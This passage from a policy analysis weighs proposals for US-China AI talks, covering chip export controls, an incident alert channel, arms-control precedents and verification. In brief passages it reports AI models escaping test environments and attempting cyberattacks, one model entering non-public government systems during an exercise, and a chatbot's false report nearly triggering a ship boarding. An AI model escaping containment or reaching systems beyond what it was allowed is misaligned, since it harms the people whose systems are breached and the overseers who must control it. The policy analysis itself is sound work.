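Two of his friends disagree with him. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the nuclear comparison is weak because a bomb looks quite different from a civilian reactor, whereas the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work. It would therefore be hard to define what a treaty banned. McGuire argues that the chip controls will hurt China more as models need more computing power, so Washington would be trading them away just as they became most useful.

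Washington also may not need to trade chips for everything in Mallaby's agreement, because China might restrict dangerous models for its own reasons. Mallaby thought this quite likely when his interviewer raised it, and Anthropic's memo describes Chinese laboratories as already keeping more of their best models private. But Mallaby said Beijing might forbid such models at home and still let companies publish them abroad, where they would mainly disrupt Western networks. If so, a commitment not to publish them abroad is the part worth trading chips for, and Washington should find out what China plans to do anyway before it offers any.

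### Keeping chips out of the talks

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, supports talks but would reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. He considers such a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. He is more hopeful than he might have been in 2024, because Chinese institutions have begun to invest in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has tested models for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

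MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the dialogue should not be a negotiation. Each government would adopt safety measures because it saw the need for them, without making them conditional on the other's, an approach they call "parallel", a word borrowed from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. They would exclude from the talks chips, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models. China has built much of its AI strategy on open models, so it would see such pressure as a way to hold it back. This is a serious problem for Mallaby's plan, which requires China to stop publishing its strongest models.

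They also apply the rule to Washington, which they say should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese AI can do. They think McGuire and Triolo both expect too much. McGuire hopes for eventual limits on both countries, and Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on matters such as AI cyberattacks.

This approach protects best against linkage, since a government that isn't asking for anything can't be asked for something in return. But neither side can stop the other from bringing up chips, as the Americans discovered in Geneva. And if each country does only what it would have done anyway, the talks can't produce a limit that requires either to make a sacrifice. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this for now and think such limits might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

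### Pressing China into a mutual slowdown

Some writers want the kind of limit that parallel talks rule out, one that requires a significant sacrifice. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. But in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) thought in September that neither country was ready to slow down.

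An equal slowdown would keep the United States in front, and Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or choking off something China needs, to get a deal that slows both countries. They wrote after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and after several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In an earlier article, they had urged Washington to respond to Chinese progress with collaboration instead of a race.

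If China expects to close an eight-month gap, a deal that freezes the gap leaves it worse off than no deal. A threat to widen the gap to two years could make the same deal attractive, if China believes Washington can do it. McGuire reasons in much the same way. But the threat works only if Washington drops it once China signs, and McGuire wants to keep the controls. McGuire compares helping China's AI programme to helping the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons.

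Beijing would also have to believe the threat. If Washington threatened trade in general, China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, since it controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Supply chains also found ways around earlier American tariffs, according to the same article.

A threat aimed only at computing power would be more believable, because China has fewer substitutes for it. The best targets would be chipmaking tools and chips rented abroad, since Beijing was already rejecting most of the H200s Washington had offered. Either way, the United States would have to slow down too, and in September Trump showed no interest in limits on American companies.

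### What Chinese experts ask for, and what they fear

Chinese writers link chips and safety more softly than the delegates in Geneva reportedly did. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They expected step-by-step consultations, not a single sweeping relaxation of the controls.

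The researchers also doubted that Beijing would accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. Under the January 2026 US rules, H200s bound for China must pass through the United States for testing, and they wrote that this requirement had heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Washington could therefore give up a chip control it valued without Beijing counting the sale as a concession.

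In the survey by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the same centre, asked for reciprocity, with both sides sharing incident reports, ways of testing models, and tools for detecting deepfakes. She wanted the agenda confined to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. Washington could meet most of her conditions without changing its chip export controls.

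These conditions reflect a fear that safety talks are a means of holding China back. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece in Townhall, recounts a meeting in Beijing where its American writer mentioned nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Similarly, McGuire found that some Chinese military strategists believe arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet decline.

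Someone who believes this might demand chips both for what they can do and as proof that Washington isn't trying to weaken China. Others think China's concern about safety is insincere. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official quoted in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, suggested that its purpose was "to make the Americans look bad".

How much Beijing still wants American chips is uncertain. After the May summit, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing the controls was no longer a top Chinese priority, because the controls push Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also reported less urgency. Trump first said that chips hadn't come up, then said that they had and that "something could happen on that".

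By September, looser controls were reportedly among Xi's main requests again. Chinese AI companies feel the chip shortage more than the government seems to. Anthropic's memo cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who blame export controls for holding them back. If Beijing is holding out for better chips, or for the tools to make them, Washington would have to offer something much more sensitive than the H200 to get a serious safety commitment.

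### How the proposals would work in practice

The proposals differ in what Washington would hand over and in how it would know that China had kept its side.

| Proposal | What the US gives China | What it wants back | Can it check? | Can it undo the step? | What happens to the US lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls and safety talks (McGuire, Anthropic) | Nothing beyond the talks | Limits at some later date | No known method yet | Yes, by easing the controls | Probably grows at first |
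| Looser controls for a safety pact (Mallaby) | Chips | Reviews before release; no published weights | Partly | Future sales only | Shrinks |
| Talks without chips (Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander) | Information about risks and tests | The same | Partly | It can stop sharing | Changes little |
| A mutual slowdown under threat (Goldstein and Salib) | A slower American programme and an end to the threat | A slower Chinese programme | Only with intrusive checks | Yes, but not the lost time | Depends on the terms |

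Mallaby's proposed ban on publishing model weights would be fairly easy to monitor, because anyone can download published weights. But Washington would discover a breach only after the model was available to everyone. Reviews before release would be harder to check, because a government could approve a dangerous model after a token test. A secret training run would be even harder to detect.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of that ratio adds the same amount of time to the lead, chip sales that doubled China's computing power would cut the ratio to five and leave about 70 percent of the lead, or roughly 8 to 17 months. A second doubling would leave 5 to 10 months. A limited sale might therefore be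 tolerable in return for a valuable safety commitment, but open-ended sales would use up most of the lead.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the lead depends on more than computing power. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 model alone had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to 6. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on chips it had probably bought before the October 2023 controls. Some Chinese laboratories also copy American models through distillation, collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. So the lead could shrink even if Washington refused every request, and keeping it would require better security at American companies as well as chip controls.

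The best argument for Mallaby's approach is that America's lead will probably shrink anyway, so Washington has some reason to trade part of it while it still has value. But the trade works only if China's promise outlasts the advantage China gets from the chips, and at present Washington could not be sure of that. Advanced chips would also add to China's power in the next dispute, and Fearon's model predicts further demands when a concession does that. For now, leaving chips out of a deal looks safer than selling them. Tightening the controls is harder to judge, because it might increase American leverage or speed up China's chip independence.

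### Taking chips off the table by law

Congress could write chip controls into law so that presidents could not loosen them on their own. Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain from having less power to make concessions, since the other side has no reason to press them for something they cannot give. If a law barred the sale of advanced chips to China, American officials could discuss AI accidents without anyone suspecting that they were about to bargain the controls away.

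The bills before Congress did only part of this. The GAIN AI Act would require sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before shipping them to China. It doesn't address whether China should have them, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC Official Chris McGuire on the US-China Tech Freeze* (2025). The bill would work much like a ban while chips were scarce, because American companies would buy nearly all of them, but it would block very little in a glut. Nvidia opposed the bill, according to McGuire, because of its complexity and operational constraints. He thought putting American buyers first made sense whatever one's view of exports.

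The MATCH Act aims to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones, so that China can't buy from a Dutch or Japanese company what an American one isn't allowed to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it before the Beijing summit and also unanimously approved a bill against distillation. MacCarthy and Schonander noted in July that members of Congress also wanted limits on who could use American technology in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department's November rule imposes some of those limits, but the administration can suspend it, as it did the affiliates rule.

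A legal ban would make it harder to concede chips for nothing, but also harder to trade them for worthwhile commitments. Goldstein and Salib's strategy would also suffer if throttling took the form of chip limits that the president could not lift. Congress could avoid these problems by allowing sales only after the president had published China's commitments and lawmakers had voted to approve the exchange. Requiring a vote would make it difficult to concede chips at a summit without anyone noticing. But it would also show Beijing that Washington was willing to trade chips for commitments, which McGuire and Singer don't want Beijing to believe.

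## What talks can produce without concessions, and whether they grow into binding limits

If chips stay out of the talks, American and Chinese officials can still warn each other of accidents, compare how they test models and issue joint statements. None of these requires either government to give up much, so they are the best reason to talk. But some people who favour the talks worry that an exchange of views will turn into limits that hold back American companies more than Chinese ones.

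### How the incident channel would work

Bessent's September proposal covered only AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented the channel as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Neither text the two governments published later that week repeats the national security threshold.

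If an American company's model escaped from a test and started breaking into a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing which addresses the model was using, when it got out and what the company was doing to stop it. The bank could then block those addresses, and officials in Beijing would have a reason to hold off retaliating. They would still need to check the details against the bank's records, because a government could send a false alert to disguise a deliberate attack.

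Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments still had not explained which incidents would trigger an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert. By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that the channel was running or that the dialogue session planned for November had taken place.

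The trigger for a report is hard to define. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have called this a minor company matter, while Beijing might have called it an intrusion by a foreign power. A low threshold would make real emergencies hard to spot among routine reports, but a high one would leave out cases like this.

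Each government also has reason to want to define for itself what counts as a serious threat. A commentary on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), calls this the main unresolved dispute. It reports that Beijing insists on equal treatment and does not want Washington to decide alone. It also reports that Bessent leads the American side but no Chinese agency has clearly taken responsibility for the channel.

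A hotline needs staff at all hours because a warning about a fast-moving attack is useless if it arrives the next morning. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 has operators who work around the clock and test it constantly. China's record with such lines is poor. When the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, and Beijing declined.

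According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert. They could agree on some of this in advance, for example that the sender will name a technical contact and send updates every few hours.

Huxiu also recounts a CNN report of a different kind of accident. In spring 2026, during the US-Iran conflict, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

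Huxiu suggests that the governments agreed to a channel because of the story, which CNN published two days before Bessent's proposal. Neither government has made that connection, and two days is very little time to prepare such a proposal. The episode is also not the kind an alert system handles best, because no model had escaped and the officers involved did not know that anything had gone wrong until the last moment. Governments are unlikely to volunteer news of an embarrassing near miss.

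### Whether a warning could speed up the race

A rival that receives an alert about a dangerous AI model also learns that someone has built one. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding (2026) models this problem with two competing laboratories. One laboratory finds evidence that its AI is dangerous and can publish a warning, which lets defenders fix the weakness. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so the competitor also learns that it may be falling behind and may start its next big training run sooner.

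Suppose that 60 percent of laboratories with such a finding are far ahead, and that the competitor will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the laboratory issuing a warning is one of them. If every laboratory reported its findings, the competitor would speed up after every warning. But the laboratories that are far ahead lose the most when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, which makes a warning weaker evidence of a lead. With one set of parameter values that fits the model, they report 10 percent of their findings and the others report 15 percent. There is then a 50 percent chance that a warning comes from a laboratory that is far ahead, and the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings.

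If a government makes reporting 50 percent more rewarding, reports also rise by half, to 15 and 22.5 percent. The competitor still sees a 50 percent chance that the sender is ahead, but it speeds up after three-quarters of warnings instead of half. Someone who looked only at the number and quality of reports would miss this change and consider the policy a complete success.

In the model, a laboratory's warnings also lower the overall risk, even though they sometimes provoke the competitor into rushing, if its only reason to report is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory stays silent when it expects the competitor's haste to do more harm than the fix would do good. A large enough outside reward for reporting can change this result. For governments, that reward might be the chance to announce a successful exchange at a summit.

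Ding finds that a second, confidential channel with a narrower reach can make public warnings less provocative. The line between Washington and Beijing can't offer the same protection, because the rival itself receives the alert. Ding's model describes companies, and governments may respond more slowly or have better intelligence about each other. Still, the model is a good reason to limit alerts to what happened and what the recipient should do, and to leave out how capable the AI system is.

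News about capabilities can also calm a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that can develop a dangerous military technology faster by neglecting safety. States that learn they are far apart in capability may compete less, but if they learn they are nearly level, each has more to gain from cutting corners. The danger is usually greater when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

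Estimates of the American lead in AI differ widely, so either effect is possible. If Washington believed it was two years ahead and an exchange showed that China was only four months behind, American companies might test their models less. If Beijing learned that it was further behind than it thought, it might stop trying to win quickly or spend even more on catching up. The effect therefore depends on facts that neither side knows before the exchange.

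### Subjects that rivals can safely discuss

Two groups of researchers have tried to identify good topics for such talks, one by looking for common ground and the other by looking for danger.

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked each passage that mentioned a particular risk or a way of governing AI. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion.

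The researchers found strong agreement between the two countries on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that give users too little information about how they work. The countries also agreed strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies and experts. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and watermarks for AI-made content, and weak on privacy, liability and the disclosure of information.

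The subjects with the strongest agreement are also among the least urgent for the two governments. A dialogue on whether chatbots explain themselves to users would be easy to hold, but it would do little about an escaped model or a pathogen. The American evidence is also dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect American interests to change less than the rhetoric.

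*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in four areas would make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main danger | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Partners learn about secret hardware, or plant a backdoor that hides cheating | Develop the tools openly and pay people to find flaws |
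| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | Someone uses it to build stronger models | Share only general testing software |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The methods that get the best out of a model in a test also improve it | Test less sensitive behaviour, such as false or biased answers |

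The researchers rated verification research and shared protocols safest. These ratings are judgments, and co-author Scott Singer supports talks. The paper also doesn't measure benefits, so a safe subject could still be a waste of time. But the case for protocols is strong, because a protocol on incidents would fill the main gap in the new channel. It would set out which incidents to report, what each report should include and who should receive it.

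The exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants falls in the riskier area of evaluations. The public Chinese summary of the September agreement doesn't mention testing, according to EconoTimes, and the governments have not published a list of methods to share. Bucknall and colleagues give an example of a testing technique that can also improve a model. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some products.

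Officials could start by explaining what their tests measure, since the two countries have often meant different things by the same words and the explanation reveals nothing about how to build a stronger model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, and grouped this with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. American testers were more interested in how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what that person could find online. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing blunt questions and still fail the American one by helping a patient user with each small step.

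In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Washington gained from sharing them because a Soviet accident could have started a war. An AI equivalent might be a reliable way to stop a runaway model. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model of technology races, warns that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. A rival with a more reliable way to stop a runaway model might release one that it would otherwise have held back.

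### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The clearest joint result so far on AI and weapons is the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in November 2024. They also agreed, more vaguely, that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The joint statement was not a concession by Washington, which had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made such a joint statement with the United States before. Each government could now hold the other to it, and military officers on both sides had a reason to raise the subject again.

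The agreement left out a great deal. Bucknall and colleagues say it also covers the use of AI in nuclear command and control systems, but the White House account of the meeting contains no such promise. Either country could therefore use AI to watch for missile launches, judge whether an alarm is real or recommend targets, as long as a person makes the final decision. The leaders did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. They also said nothing specific about conventional weapons, which Bessent says Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen two years later.

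The cargo ship incident shows why the earlier steps matter. People were in control throughout that operation, and they nearly boarded a Chinese vessel because they trusted a chatbot's output. An officer with ten minutes to judge a missile warning would have much less chance to catch such a mistake. Each side could usefully explain next how its officers check an AI system's output, in general terms that don't reveal where any weapon is.

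### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Supporters of talks can also cite a promise that seems to have changed China's behavior, at least for a time. For years, Chinese hackers had stolen designs and business plans from American companies. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers over such thefts. In April 2015 President Barack Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. By late August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, his officials were preparing to use that power against Chinese companies.

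Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They also set up regular talks between senior officials on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases. The promise did not cover spying for national security, which both countries continued.

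In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 groups it suspected of working from China. The number of successful break-ins it traced to them had dropped by about 90 percent in two years, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure had all contributed.

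People disagreed almost at once about whether China was keeping the agreement. Within a month another security company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts to hack American technology and drug companies. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement, and a month later American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers. Some analysts believe the hacking had moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to catch. If so, FireEye's count exaggerated the improvement. Others think China cut back for a year or two and resumed as relations with Washington worsened.

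The agreement did involve some concession, since Washington held back sanctions it had been ready to impose in return for a promise from China. But both sides agreed to the exchange, and Washington could have imposed the sanctions later if China broke its word. The episode is good evidence that pressure and talks together can produce a useful promise, but weaker evidence for dialogue alone, because nobody knows what Xi would have agreed to without the threat.

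The agreement also shows why being able to count violations would matter for AI. Security companies could see some of the break-ins and publish the numbers, but nobody outside a laboratory can easily count the dangerous models it has trained in secret.

### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the AI talks before the Beijing summit but warned against any formal agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that useful conversations can "drift into binding constraints" that hold back only the countries that obey them. The paper recommends that the two governments identify shared concerns, set up crisis channels and work towards voluntary norms, citing the Cold War hotline as a model. It uses two treaties as examples of what can go wrong.

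In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. R Street is partly right to blame the treaty for shaping the other navies around limits that Japan later abandoned. The United States had also promised not to build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines, which left both more exposed when Japan attacked in 1941.

But R Street's account makes Japan's exit sound more sudden than it was. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936, so the other countries had two years to prepare. The treaty also allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers to Japan's 315,000. With its much larger economy, the United States could have built far more without a treaty, though Congress had shown little wish to pay for it. For much of the period, the United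 States chose not to build up to its limits in other types of ship.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the better warning. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed bad meat and admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have established the cause.

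Even so, the convention did not make the United States give up a weapons programme it would otherwise have kept. President Richard Nixon had ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because he thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The harm came from false confidence, because a government that believes a ban is working may spend less on defences. This could happen with AI too.

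Both treaties came out of negotiations, although R Street ends by claiming that they began as talk. On the first day of the Washington conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 ships, and named them. The convention grew out of a British proposal for a ban. The two cases are therefore evidence about what happens when states sign limits that they can't enforce, but they are little evidence about whether an exchange of views tends to lead to such limits.

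Other talks have not grown into binding limits. American and Chinese naval officers have met under a maritime safety agreement since 1998, with interruptions when Beijing was angry about other issues, but the meetings have not led to limits on either navy. The Moscow hotline came into use in the same year as the first treaty on nuclear tests, but it can't have led diplomats into negotiating about tests, because they had been doing so since 1958.

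Technical cooperation sometimes helps create a binding limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of their underground nuclear tests, but many Americans doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with stronger checks. R Street's principle would have ruled out this limit, even though the experiment had removed the main reason to fear it.

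Critics can argue that even an unsigned, voluntary norm may bind one country more than the other. If both governments announced that companies should test models for certain dangers, an American company that skipped a test might face lawsuits, hostile reporters and questions in Congress, while a Chinese company would mainly have to satisfy its own government. But Beijing can give its companies orders that Washington can't give American ones, so the norm could bind Chinese companies more if Chinese leaders took the danger seriously.

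The Trump administration seems unlikely to let talks grow into binding rules. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Trump himself rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A later president might see it differently. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, but presidents can make less formal agreements alone, and those could still change what American companies do.

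### Why checks can expose secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the inspections needed to detect cheating on an agreement can also reveal where a country is vulnerable. If inspectors need to see more than a government can safely show them, the two sides will keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

Suppose inspectors must visit at least half of a country's weapons sites to be confident it isn't cheating. If the country can safely open 70 percent of its sites, a deal is possible. If it can open only 30 percent before an enemy learns enough to plan a successful attack, even sincere promises won't help, because neither side can prove it is keeping them.

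Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government feared that UN weapons inspectors would help its enemies find targets. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Iraq, and the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998.

AI may be an even harder case. An inspector with enough access to a data centre might copy a model worth billions of dollars, whereas one counting missiles can't take them away. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even a simple check on the amount of computing power could reveal a centre's security systems. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, because a model's number of parameters (the internal values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do. Chips and electricity are easier to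 measure, but measuring them doesn't reveal what a laboratory is training.

Researchers are looking for checks that reveal less. Bucknall and colleagues compare them with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with approved cameras of limited resolution. A device inside a data centre might similarly confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size and report nothing else. Such tools are at an early stage, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

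The current dialogue is unlikely to produce a limit on AI that can be reliably verified, whatever the officials intend. Critics have more reason to worry about a limit without verification, because leaders can agree to one quickly. American officials could guard against this by treating verification as a subject for joint research and refusing to discuss binding limits until someone has shown that the checks work.

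### Safeguards and whether Washington has adopted them

People on several sides of the argument want rules to keep the dialogue useful and limited to its original purpose. By early December 2026, the two governments had visibly adopted only some of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts on both delegations | Keep the talks on how AI fails | No published list of participants |
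| Separate tracks for trade and safety | Prevent a swap of chips for promises | Chip controls left out in September, but the same officials led both subjects |
| A written list of excluded subjects | Let officials refuse a request without causing offence | A spoken statement only |
| Reciprocity | Make sure that both sides give information | In the agreed wording, but with no known exchange so far |
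| Reports to Congress | Expose a gradual slide into concessions | Not in the September texts |

R Street thinks the Treasury has "no business" setting technical norms for AI, and fears that finance officials will make commitments so that summits have results to show. It also complains that Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to the earlier talks. Engineers could discuss how a model escaped or why a test failed, but they would also know more secrets and might reveal them. They would need clear instructions about what not to share.

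Trade and safety are not fully separated. Stanciuc reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Yet the trade negotiators still handle AI, and an official who needs a tariff deal the same day may be more flexible about it. But Vice Premier He Lifeng has more influence in Beijing than a technical expert would, and a warning given to him may reach Xi quickly.

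Writing down the excluded subjects would make Greer's statement harder to abandon. The list could name chip controls, model weights, methods for improving performance in sensitive tests, and the security of particular laboratories. Beijing would probably want to add its own subjects, such as its policy on open models. Publishing the list would also let outsiders see whether a later meeting had covered an excluded subject.

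Bessent said in New York that he wanted relations built on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times, but reciprocity in incident reporting is hard to judge. If American companies report ten incidents and Chinese companies none, China may be hiding its failures, or it may have had fewer. The two sides could reduce this problem with a standard reporting form and regular drills. Washington could also begin with incidents that are already public, and share more only when China does the same.

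Congress may already have some of the information it needs. Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to send it the text of important non-binding arrangements with other countries as well as binding agreements, and the chair of the relevant committee can request a particular one in writing. The law would cover any memorandum setting up the channel, but not what officials say in meetings. To follow those conversations, lawmakers would need regular confidential briefings on what each side had asked for and what the Americans had shared.
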